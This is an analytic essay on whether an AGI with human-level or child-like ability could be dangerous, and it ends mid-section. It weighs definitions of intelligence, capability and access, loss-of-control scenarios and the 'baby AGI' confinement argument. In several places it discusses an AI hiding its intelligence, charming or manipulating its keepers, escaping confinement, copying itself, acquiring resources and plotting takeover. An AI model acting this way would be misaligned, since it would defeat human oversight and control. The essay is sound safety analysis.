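# Could an AI no smarter than a person, or than a young child, be dangerous?

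## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Several large companies are openly trying to build it. Many researchers think it could be dangerous, and they often have in mind superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. But AGI could also be a human-level AI, which does intellectual tasks about as well as an average adult, or a less able system.

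Some people doubt that a modest AGI would threaten anyone. Their argument starts from young children and has six steps:

1. General intelligence is what makes a system an AGI. No particular skill is.
2. A young child has general intelligence.
3. A young child is not dangerous.
4. Copying oneself and gathering resources are further abilities, which general intelligence does not guarantee.
5. The first AGI may be less able than an average adult.
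6. So an AGI at or below human level need not be dangerous.

Steps 1 to 3 refute the simple view that general intelligence is enough to make something dangerous. If it were, every four-year-old would be dangerous. This part of the argument is valid. Step 4 addresses the obvious objection that a machine, unlike a child, could spread copies of itself over the internet and collect money and computers. Step 5 is needed because the comparison with a child would be irrelevant if every AGI started out as a genius. It is less clear whether the conclusion in step 6 follows, and that depends mostly on what a few words mean.

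### What counts as general intelligence

The broadest definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, went through the definitions that psychologists and others had proposed and boiled them down to one idea: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". An environment can be a game, a maze, an exam or anything else that responds to actions and pays out a reward. They then turned the idea into a formula:

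$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the system under test, which could be a person, an animal or a program, and $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the system can expect to earn in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit. The system's "universal intelligence", $\Upsilon$, is the sum of the weighted rewards over all environments in $E$.

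A made-up example shows how heavily the weights favor simple environments. Suppose there are only three environments: a shape-matching game (3 bits), a small maze (5 bits) and chess (12 bits). A four-year-old scores 0.9 in the matching game, 0.6 in the maze and 0 at chess, while a chess computer scores a perfect 1 at chess and 0 in the other two. The child's total is 0.9/8 + 0.6/32, or about 0.13, and the computer's is 1/4096, or about 0.0002. By this measure, the child is more than 500 times as intelligent as the computer.

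Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a program that only keeps a table of which action earned a reward after which observation. They also describe a playground slide, where a system can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a larger one on the way down. Programs that look only one step ahead mostly stay at the bottom, a problem young children do not have.

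So a child has general intelligence on this measure, in the sense of scoring far above a narrow specialist. The measure ranks agents but sets no pass mark, and it is hard to say how far below an adult the child would score. The gap might be small, because the simplest environments count most towards the score, and a child and an adult would both do well in those. Legg and Hutter are unsure how high even an adult would score, because much of the human brain is set up to process information from human senses. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the formula serves as a definition and not as a practical test.

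The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The child's score would drop a long way if the weights favoured, say, the tasks adults do for a living.

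Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, puts the emphasis on learning instead. For François Chollet, an AI researcher, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into new skills over some range of tasks. Skill itself is only the output. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks they could not prepare for, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. Tasks count for more when the practice examples give less of the answer away, and Chollet measures this "generalization difficulty" as a fraction:

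$$GD = \frac{H(S_{\text{test}} \mid S_{\text{practice}})}{H(S_{\text{test}})}$$

$S_{\text{practice}}$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples. $S_{\text{test}}$ is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and $H(S_{\text{test}})$ is its length. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that could convert the practice solution into the test solution. If the practice solution already works on the test, the fraction is zero and the task requires no adaptation.

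A young child does very well by this standard, perhaps nearly as well as an adult. Chollet leans on a theory from developmental psychology which credits humans with a small stock of inborn assumptions: that the world contains solid, lasting objects, that some of those objects are agents with goals, plus a feel for small numbers and basic geometry. From that start, a few years of experience get a child to fluent speech. Being unable to do long division does not count against a four-year-old who has had no lessons in it. People already think this way about schoolchildren, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes: they tend to call the fast learners gifted, and not the walking encyclopedias. (Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a "child machine" and then educate it had a similar spirit.)

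Learning efficiency is a poor guide to danger. Chollet points out that developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, however inefficiently it learns. A program that needed a million examples to learn to break into a server can still break into one. A slow learner with an enormous training set could therefore rank below a child on Chollet's measure and still be capable of far more harm.

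No young child could meet the third definition. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human abilities, to divide the mind into ten parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each part is worth 10 percent, and an AGI must score 100 percent. A four-year-old would earn points for following speech, recognising pictures and remembering last week's story, and would score higher on long-term storage than OpenAI's GPT-5 did in 2025. The child would earn almost nothing for reading and writing, or for mathematics, which goes up to calculus.

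Step 2 is false on this definition because the child lacks the breadth and depth of ability it requires. Step 5 is also false, because an AI less able than an average adult cannot match a well-educated one and so would not be an AGI yet. But Hendrycks and colleagues directly support step 4. They list "Self-Sustaining AI", which can keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, as a separate kind of system that could arrive before or after AGI.

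Other writers define AGI even more demandingly. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, reserves the term for a system that can learn anything that any agent can learn. By that definition, no human qualifies, and AGI is the same as superintelligence. The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects that "human-level" doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He defines full AGI as high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence together, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Someone who uses the word this way and calls AGI dangerous is making a claim about a highly autonomous system with top human abilities, so the example of a four-year-old doesn't count against it.

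So people on the two sides can easily talk past each other. The argument requires that general intelligence come in degrees, as it does for Legg and Hutter and for Chollet, and that the term "AGI" not specify the degree. The argument should be judged with the terms used this way, since otherwise it fails by definition and nobody learns anything about the risk.

### Capability, access and motive

An AI system needs capability, access and motive to do harm on its own initiative, just as a burglar has to know how to open a lock, be able to get to the door and want what is behind it. *Capability* is what a system can do if it tries and has the means. *Access* is the tools, accounts, money, machines and people it can act through ("affordances" in some papers). *Motive* is what it tends to aim at, whether or not it can achieve it (often "propensity" in papers).

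General intelligence is a matter of capability, but Step 3, that young children are not dangerous, also involves resources and motives. A child knows little, has no bank account and mostly wants to play, and we can't tell which of these makes children harmless just from the fact that they are. An AI could share one of these limits without the others.

Even the word "can" needs care, because people often switch between two meanings of it when they make claims about AI. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) borrows a distinction from philosophy between generic and specific abilities. "Jian can hit a home run" may be true of a baseball player who is asleep, but "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is true only if Jian is at bat.

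Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published a more detailed version of the distinction in 2023. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, separates three senses in which a system can do something.

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do given any access whatsoever. A chatbot that sits in cold storage, on a disk that nobody has loaded, still has the absolute capability to chat.
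- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with the access it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection lacks this contextual capability.
- *Reachable capabilities* include whatever it could do after using its present access to gain more. Their example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could browse to an online calculator and get the answer there.

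Giving an AI more access enlarges the other two sets but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. A harmless AI can become a problem when someone gives it a company credit card. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine any decision that widens a system's access. They count wide distribution as access too, since a system that talks to a million people might act through any of them.

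Reachable capabilities matter most in step 4. Suppose an AI has an email account and no money. Sending email is a contextual capability. If the AI can also persuade a stranger to pay it for work, then whatever that money buys becomes reachable, including rented computers on which it might run copies of itself. People who make the child argument are right to single out resource acquisition and self-replication, because these abilities let a system turn a little access into a lot. A system that lacks them keeps roughly the access its owners gave it.

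Access also has a legal or administrative side. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from *permissions*, a system's authorisations to use them. An AI may be connected to the payments system but still need a human signature for each payment. They warn that future, highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances and permissions, which is another way for reachable capabilities to exceed contextual ones.

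Motive is also a separate matter. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually refused requests for harmful content but could produce it, as users showed when they found a way around its safeguards. The definitions of general intelligence above leave motive open. Legg and Hutter supply the goal from outside, as a reward. Chollet explicitly does not try to model why a system should pursue its task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave autonomous agency out of their construct and do not settle whether performance on request is enough. A system that answered every question brilliantly but never started anything by itself might therefore count as an AGI.

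That is less reassuring than it seems, because an AI can cause harm without having a hostile motive of its own. Its user may have one. Stix and colleagues also argue that "pure malfunctions" could trigger a loss of control even if developers had fully solved the problem of giving AI systems the right aims.

### Dangerous by intelligence alone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "artificial intelligence hazard" comes close to what people on both sides have in mind. In such a hazard, the threat comes "primarily from the cognitive sophistication of the program" rather than from the actuators the system starts with, meaning its arms, wheels, weapons or other means of acting on the world. Bostrom contrasts this with a "robot hazard". For instance, an autonomous vehicle that can launch explosive missiles on its own initiative would be dangerous even if its software were unintelligent.

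An AI that has few actuators at the start may gain more later. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence that can exchange only text with its human gatekeepers might hack or talk its way out, and then get people or robots to do things for it. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, it has small contextual capabilities but vast reachable capabilities. Bostrom also says that an AI would need to be very advanced to pose a significant threat through its own ingenuity and agency, and he ties the existential risk to reasoning powers greater than a human's. His view on that point is similar to that of people who doubt that a childlike AGI would be dangerous.

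"Dangerous by intelligence alone" can be read in two ways. On the *strict reading*, the system has no access of any kind. It sits in a sealed box with no network, no screen and no gatekeeper to talk to. Step 6 is then true, because such a system harms nobody. But a superintelligence in the same box, or in cold storage, would harm nobody either. Since the strict reading makes minds at every level of intelligence harmless, it gives no special reason to think that minds at or below human level are safe.

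On the *ordinary reading*, the system has whatever access people usually give AI systems. People call petrol flammable, even though it doesn't burn without oxygen, because the word describes what petrol does in ordinary air. "Dangerous" similarly describes what a system could do under its usual conditions. Current AI systems talk with large numbers of people, and many can also use the web, write and run code, and access somebody's files and accounts.

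This is the reading that matters for policy, but under it the answer can change over time. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to put AI into higher-stakes settings, with broader access and more permissions. An AI of fixed ability could therefore be safe with one year's ordinary access and unsafe with the next year's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February 2026, said that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. It also said that rules about access and permissions would help determine whether future systems pose such a risk.

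### How much harm

"Dangerous" also covers a very wide range of outcomes, and the six-step argument may hold for some of them and fail for others. Three grades are enough for most purposes:

- *Local damage* affects a limited number of people or organisations, and others can contain it. An AI wipes a company's records or empties somebody's savings account.
- *Catastrophe* means great harm to very many people, which is difficult and expensive to stop.
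- *Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will.

These grades resemble a scale that Stix and colleagues built by plotting twelve loss-of-control scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Their mildest category, "Deviation", covers events too small to meet the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level emergencies. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage but can be contained. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. Takeover differs from this top category because people could survive it. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment off their scale because they consider it too uncertain.

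How intelligent an AI must be to cause a loss of control surely differs from grade to grade. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on this in the definitions they reviewed. Some authors suggest that loss of control becomes possible once AI is more intelligent than humans, others speak of superintelligence, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets the lowest threshold, arguing that AI far below superintelligence can cause individuals and groups to lose varying degrees of control, and that this has long been possible.

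It is hard to deny that an AI can do local damage without being very intelligent. A buggy trading program with no general intelligence can ruin its owner. Step 3 is not quite true for local damage, since a four-year-old with matches can burn down a house, and the matches make the difference, not the child's intellect. If step 6 means that a modest AGI could not do even local damage, it is almost certainly wrong. The dispute is more interesting for catastrophe and takeover, because a lone child does seem incapable of causing either.

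### "Does not guarantee" is weaker than "will lack"

According to Step 4, general intelligence *does not guarantee* the ability to copy oneself or gather resources. This claim is modest and probably correct. Legg and Hutter's formula allows a rough calculation. One possible environment gives reward only for renting a server and installing a working copy of oneself on it. The shortest program that describes this environment would be long. Even if it took only 100 bits, the environment's weight would be $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. A system that failed there completely would lose at most that much from its score, so it could still score almost perfectly.

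Let $p$ be the probability that an AGI at or below human level has these abilities. "Does not guarantee" means only that $p$ is less than 1, while "will lack" means that $p$ is zero or close enough to ignore. Step 4 is true whether $p$ is 0.01 or 0.9, but people would plan differently for those two cases.

Step 6 has a matching ambiguity. If "need not be dangerous" means that some possible AGI of modest ability would be harmless, the conclusion follows but is too weak to reassure anyone. If it means that the AGI people actually build can be expected to be harmless, the conclusion requires a low $p$, or some reason to think that access or motive will be missing. Step 4 provides neither, so it can be true while step 6, in the sense people care about, is false.

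There is some reason to think that $p$ is well above zero. Chollet notes that in humans, results across all tests of intelligence correlate, and he compares this to physical fitness. A fit person may not be able to swim, but someone choosing strangers for a swimming team would sensibly start with the fit ones. Legg and Hutter likewise describe intelligence as a very general ability that affects many kinds of performance. The $2^{-100}$ calculation covers failure in only one environment. If a system could not copy itself because it was bad at planning, for example, it would also do badly in a great many other environments, which would lower its score further.

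The correlation holds among humans, but AI systems may not follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues found "jagged" profiles in the models they tested, with high scores in some abilities and severe gaps in others. Such a system might write excellent software but forget by the next day which servers it had rented. The human pattern therefore justifies little more than a guess about $p$, and better evidence has to come from tests of the particular abilities.

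The number of systems also matters. The argument is about "the first AGI", but others would presumably follow. If each of twenty modest AGIs had a 10 percent chance of being able to copy itself and gather resources, and these chances were independent, the probability that at least one could do so would be $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent. In reality the chances would not be independent, because developers use similar methods and data, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it would still be higher than 10 percent.

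An AI could also do serious harm without copying itself or acquiring resources. Alongside Self-Sustaining AI, Hendrycks and colleagues list "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce dangerous new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. Either could arrive before AGI. Yampolskiy argues that an AI does not have to be general to be dangerous, because being better than humans in a few strategic domains is enough. An AI with a jagged profile could be no better than an ordinary adult on average, or a good deal worse, and still be far better than any human in one of those domains.

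## The comparison with a young child

People compared AI with a child long before many of them worried about AI safety. Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write all the code for a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, even if they discarded none of their work. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that imitated a child's mind and then educate it. He compared a newborn's brain to a new notebook, with a little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped the mechanism would be simple enough to program. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. If one child machine learned badly, the experimenter could try another.

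Turing expected his pupil to have no legs and perhaps no eyes. He didn't think this would matter much, because Helen Keller had shown that education only requires teacher and pupil to communicate somehow. He had taught a few things to a simple child machine of his own, using rewards and punishments. He did not claim that such a machine would be safe. He thought its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also thought that learned behaviour could never be completely reliable, because if it were, the machine could not unlearn it.

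In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), the AGI researchers Bieger, Thórisson and Wang based an argument about safety on the child machine. They were answering people who wanted to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee a safe design. They argue that nobody can give that guarantee, because an AGI has to learn, and what it learns depends on a world its designers can't foresee. In their view, though, it starts out with no experience and with only the knowledge and resources that people give it. To threaten humanity it would have to grow enormously, which would take more or better hardware, software, knowledge or skill. Its keepers could prevent this by confining, monitoring and resetting the system.

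The usual objection to confining an AGI is that it would charm its guards or hide how intelligent it is. Bieger and colleagues reply that this assumes superior intelligence, which a baby doesn't have. They add that even the most extreme predictions don't have an AGI going from fairly harmless to an existential threat in a single step, so people would have a chance to intervene. The system's upbringing would then largely determine what sort of adult it became, and people could let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with.

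They also doubt that a grown AGI would be quick to attack. A real system juggles many goals with limited time to think, and it might never conclude that humans are its rivals. If it did, it would know that it makes mistakes and that a failed bid for power could destroy it. It couldn't even be sure that no stronger AI was lying in wait with the same plan. (They leave human misuse out of the discussion.)

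The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a shorter version, "The Argument From Childhood", in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk posted on the site Idle Words. He argued that even the smartest person starts out helpless and needs years of contact with the world and other people. An AI might develop faster, but Cegłowski thought it was unclear how much faster. Events in the real world take seconds or longer, and the first AI would have only humans to interact with, so it would have to develop at a human pace. He added that among animals, childhood gets longer as intelligence increases, and concluded that people might have to care for an AI for decades before it was capable of enslaving them.

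These arguments are mostly about timing. According to them, an AGI would have a long and visible childhood in which people could study it, teach it and stop it if necessary. For that, the AGI has to resemble a child in more than its general intelligence, because children are manageable for other reasons too. Young children know little, have weak bodies and live under adult supervision. They have no money or legal standing. They grow slowly, love the people who look after them and can't plan far ahead, and each is a single individual.

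### Knowledge

A four-year-old can't forge a signature or write a computer program, and doesn't know how a bank works. *Safe Baby AGI* and Cegłowski's talk both assume that an AI would begin in the same state, but today's language models don't. Their developers train them to predict the next piece of text across a large share of everything people have written. By the time customers can use a model, it has already learned from chemistry textbooks, software manuals and detailed accounts of famous frauds.

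Bieger and colleagues gave "learning to read or gaining internet access (whichever comes last)" as an example of a worrying acquisition, because a system that could do both would be able to take in vast amounts of knowledge. They wanted keepers to prevent this in the early stages. Language models, however, take in that knowledge from the start, because developers create them largely by training them on text from the internet. Developers still have room for supervision, since the model takes no actions in the world while it is learning to predict text. They can also test it before they release it, although by then it knows more facts than any of its testers.

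Cegłowski's point about human timescales has a similar problem. Nobody can watch a year of events in an afternoon, but a computer can very quickly process text that records what other people have already watched. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would cover about 44 million words a year. A leading model's training text could plausibly run to ten trillion words, which would take that reader more than 200,000 years.

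Cegłowski himself gave the reason in the same talk. He said AI was succeeding because people poured "absolutely massive amounts of data into relatively simple neural networks". He also argued that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation rather than to single minds, so Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make another chip. A language model on that island would still have what it had learned from much of civilisation's writing, but it would be limited by its lack of access to factories.

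### Learning from text and learning from experience

One serious reply to this is that knowing what people have written is different from being able to find things out. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, has defended this view for years. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes language models as "cultural technologies" that, like writing, print and libraries, pass on what somebody has already discovered. Children also discover things for themselves, by acting on the world and seeing what happens. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty, 2024) draws a similar contrast for language, which children learn through several senses while interacting with people, and which models learn from vastly more text.

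If that is right, reading a great deal does not make an AI less childlike in the way that matters, just as holding dangerous information does not make a national library dangerous.

Yiu and colleagues tested the idea with a puzzle about tools. Suppose you have to draw a circle without a compass, and you can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but it won't help you draw a circle, while the teapot will because you can trace around its bottom. In one version of the task, people and models chose the object that goes best with a compass, which only requires familiar associations. In the other, they chose the object that would solve the problem. The team tested 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models. They gave the models each question with the options in six different orders, because the order affected the answers.

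| | Chose the object that goes with the tool | Chose the object that does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3–7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing would score about 33 percent. The oldest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, did far worse than that on the practical question, which suggests that it systematically chose the ruler. This is the mistake one would expect from a system that relies on word associations. GPT-4 mostly avoided it. The children scored about 9 percentage points higher than GPT-4, but this gap is only suggestive because it is about 1.7 standard errors. The gap between the children and the other models is much harder to attribute to chance.

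The second line of research used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when the right blocks are placed on it. In some versions any one blicket sets it off, and in others it takes two together. Blickets are unfamiliar to everyone, so remembered facts are of little use. Four-year-olds who could play freely with a virtual detector worked out which blocks were blickets and set off the machine. The researchers then described the children's experiments in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models did not work out the underlying rule. Two systems that learn by trial and error also struggled, even after far more practice than the children had. Answers from some of the language models cited the researchers' own earlier papers as their source, so these models were still relying partly on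 existing text.

This comparison was a little unfair to the language models, because they only read about experiments that a child had chosen. Researchers have since let models choose their own. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study with this design, in which the models reliably found "or" rules, where any blicket turns on the machine, but failed on "and" rules, where it takes several. The paper notes that adults share this bias but young children don't.

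A newer study, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, 2026), got different results again. It renamed the blickets "nexioms" to make prior knowledge less useful. Participants had four objects and could test any combination as often as they liked. They then had to say which objects were nexioms and whether the rule was "and" or "or", a choice among 32 possible explanations. On the harder "and" rule, 34 of 51 adults got everything right, and GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 trials. In its successful trials, GPT-5 needed slightly fewer tests than the successful adults did, though more than the very best of them. The other five models got everything right in between 1 and 15 of 24 trials.

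The 24 trials were six puzzles that each model tried four times, so the exact score is only a rough measure. Samiei and colleagues also did not retest children. But GPT-5, from 2025, could already discover a hidden rule by running its own experiments, about as well as an adult or better. The weak results of the 2023 models are therefore no longer good evidence that an AI of this kind must lack a small child's ability to find things out.

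Other differences may last longer. Yiu and colleagues stress that children are curious and explore without being asked, whereas GPT-5 explored the nexiom machine because the researchers gave it the task. The human results also show how much learning depends on contact with the world. Under the "and" rule, 69 percent of people who ran their own tests picked out the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched somebody else's tests and 12 percent of those who proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's. An AI that can only read is in a position rather like that of the people who watched, while one with tools can see the results of its own actions.

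Even if Gopnik's distinction held perfectly, it would not show that AI is as harmless as a child. Most criminals use methods that other people worked out, and a system that could only imitate might still follow a known recipe for fraud or for breaking into a badly protected computer. A four-year-old experiments better than many past language models but can't do either. Innovation matters more in a long campaign against people who notice and fight back, so Gopnik's distinction is a stronger reply to concerns about takeover than to concerns about local damage.

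### Weak bodies and loaded guns

Two-year-olds pose little threat to the public because they are small, not because they are gentle. Tremblay (2007), in *The development of youth violence*, reports that studies following large groups of children into adulthood found that physical aggression peaks between the end of the second and the end of the fourth year. The psychologist Brad Bushman told The New York Times that toddlers use physical aggression even more than members of violent youth gangs do, and added, "Thank God toddlers don't carry weapons." Most children learn to control themselves before they reach full size.

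Very young children in the United States have unintentionally shot and killed themselves and other people. *Unintentional Firearm Injury Deaths Among Children and Adolescents Aged 0–17 Years* (Wilson, Mintz and colleagues, 2023) found 1,262 unintentional gun deaths in that age group in official records for 2003 to 2021. In 212 cases, a child aged five or under had fired the fatal shot at himself or herself. In another 48, a child aged two to five had shot somebody else. Very young children therefore fired the shots in at least 260 deaths. The records are incomplete because states joined the system in different years and the analysis leaves out Florida.

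Everytown for Gun Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, keeps a separate count from news reports that includes injuries. Cannon, Reese and colleagues (2023) used it in *Preventable tragedies* to study 2015 to 2021, when children aged five or under unintentionally shot somebody in 763 incidents, killing 287 people and wounding 497. About three quarters of these children shot only themselves. When they shot someone else, 30 percent of the victims were adults. Everytown's *Ten Years of Preventable Tragedies* (2021, since updated) extends the count to the end of 2024, for a total of 1,165 shooters aged five or under.

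So the four-year-old with matches is not a far-fetched exception to step 3, the claim that young children aren't dangerous.

These children did not need to be clever to fire a gun. When the victim was five or under and Wilson and colleagues knew how the owner had stored the gun, it was unlocked in about 95 percent of cases and loaded in about 97 percent. In 28 percent of the deaths in this age group with known circumstances, the shooter had mistaken the gun for a toy. The number of shootings also doesn't rise steadily with ability. The figures from Cannon and colleagues work out at about 127 incidents per year of age for children up to five, and about 75 for those between six and thirteen, who are stronger and much more intelligent. The number rises again among teenagers. Storage seems to matter a good deal. States that required owners to lock up any gun not in their possession had 72 percent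 fewer unintentional shootings by children, relative to population, than states with no storage law, after allowing for gun ownership and several other differences. The researchers say they can't establish that the laws caused this difference, but the correlation fits the idea that these deaths come from access to guns.

Data on shootings by children also give some support to the comparison. Everytown cites an estimate that 6.7 million American children live with unsecured guns, and counts about 360 unintentional shootings by children a year. That is about one shooting a year for every 19,000 of those children, so even with a gun in reach, a given child will very probably hurt nobody. Nearly all of the incidents also have a single victim. Access to a gun let these children cause local damage, but it could not have made any of them a threat to a country.

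Small children act on the world almost entirely with their hands, so their weakness limits nearly everything they do. An AI has no muscles, but it can act through a network, where physical strength is irrelevant. It could also gain a strong body as soon as someone connected it to one, whereas a child takes about fifteen years to grow one. People are starting to connect general models to machines. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller, and *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compared several models in that role.

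Teenagers who break into computer systems are better evidence about a human-level AI than about a childlike one, although they are sometimes cited as proof that children can be dangerous through intelligence. A sixteen-year-old reasons much as an adult does and may have years of practice with computers. These cases still help show which limits matter. Teenage intruders usually have little money and no legal power to sign a contract, and they may live under their parents' supervision, but they can do real damage with just knowledge and a network connection.

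### Supervision, money and growing up

Parents are a safeguard only if they know what their child can do. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research in which parents often misjudged whether their child knew where the family gun was and what the child would do after finding it. Many gun owners with children trusted that their child could tell a real gun from a toy.

In some ways developers are better placed than parents, because they can record everything an AI writes, pause it, or restore yesterday's version. Bieger and colleagues rely on such tools, but their confidence that an AI's keepers would notice early growth depends on the AI starting with little ability and improving slowly where its keepers can see it. Developers of language models often find out what a model can do by testing it after much of the learning is over, so Turing's remark about the ignorant teacher describes them quite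 well.

The tool puzzle shows how abrupt the changes can be. The score for picking a useful object rose from 9 percent with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022, to 76 percent with GPT-4, released in March 2023. These were separate models, and a finished model's weights usually stay fixed, so in that respect it doesn't grow as a child does. For the people around it, though, the change is like having a toddler replaced by a much older child. Bieger and colleagues may well be right that no single step leads from harmless to deadly, but if the steps are this big, people need to measure each one carefully before they give a new model the access its predecessor had.

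Like a young child, an AI has no money or legal standing of its own, and no bank will open an account in a program's name. But parents rarely let a four-year-old manage the household finances, while companies do connect AI systems to their accounts. An AI with that access can spend its owner's money under its owner's legal identity.

### Attachment, plans and being one of a kind

*Safe Baby AGI* relies mainly on upbringing. Bieger and colleagues suggest teaching an AGI the value of relationships and guiding it through stages of moral development, as one would with a child. Gopnik has likewise proposed that people who want AI to share human goals should look to parents, grandparents and preschool teachers, because they raise children to have good aims. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, agrees with De Kai that AI is something to raise and not just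 defend against, but disagrees about who the parents are.

Upbringing works on children partly because of their nature. A baby is born ready to attach itself to whoever feeds it, and later cares a great deal whether those people are pleased. A lizard lacks these dispositions and would not respond to the same treatment. An AI will respond to kindness or disapproval only to the extent that its design and training make it do so, and its builders have to get that right before the upbringing can begin. Even with humans, upbringing doesn't always work, since Tremblay says only that most children learn to control their aggression.

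The nearest thing to upbringing in current practice is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Yiu and colleagues call the process opaque and suspect that it may just edit out the most obvious mistakes. Turing had already noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed their number. A simple yes or no carries at most one bit, so a million of them would carry at most 125 kilobytes, about as much as 20,000 words of plain text. The model has already learned from trillions of words from other sources. Turing's remedy was to give the machine instructions in language as well, which developers now do. This helps, but it is still very different from a toddler's attachment to its mother.

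Small children do limited harm partly because they don't plan far ahead. A four-year-old who wants the biscuits on the top shelf may fetch a chair, but won't spend three weeks winning the trust of an adult who could get them. Bieger and colleagues note that an AI bent on domination would have to prepare in secret and wait for the right moment, which is well beyond any preschooler. For a while AI systems had something like this limit, and Hendrycks and colleagues found severe gaps in GPT-5's long-term memory in 2025. But customers want agents that can finish long jobs, so developers have a strong reason to remove the limit.

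A child is a single individual, and an AI is less likely to share this limit than any of the child's others. When one toddler learns to open the medicine cupboard, other toddlers don't learn it too. Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and a company may run thousands of copies at once, all with the same knowledge and the same faults.

### What survives of the comparison

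The AGI that Bieger and colleagues had in mind would learn quickly but start with almost no knowledge, in a closed laboratory with patient teachers and a reset button. It could have general intelligence as Legg and Hutter or Chollet define it, and there would still be little reason to fear it in that state. So despite the shootings, the comparison shows that a general ability to learn isn't enough to make a system dangerous.

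The comparison can't show that an AGI would arrive with a child's limits. In humans, those limits lift more or less together. Children gain knowledge and, usually, self-control as they grow stronger, and they get bank accounts and the right to sign contracts near the end of childhood, so people can tell a lot about a child from its age. Nothing ties these changes together in an AI. A language model gets its knowledge before its first day of use, and its owner can give it accounts and tools that same day, whether or not anyone has found out what it tends to aim at. Developers could choose to build something closer to Turing's blank notebook and keep it in the laboratory while it learned, but the leading ones have mostly chosen to train their models on large amounts of text before releasing them.

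## Whether general intelligence includes the ability to copy oneself

By most definitions an ordinary adult has general intelligence, but adults can't copy themselves. Having children doesn't count, since a child gets only half its genes from each parent and inherits nothing that either has learned. Conversely, a computer program with no intelligence can fill a network with copies of itself overnight.

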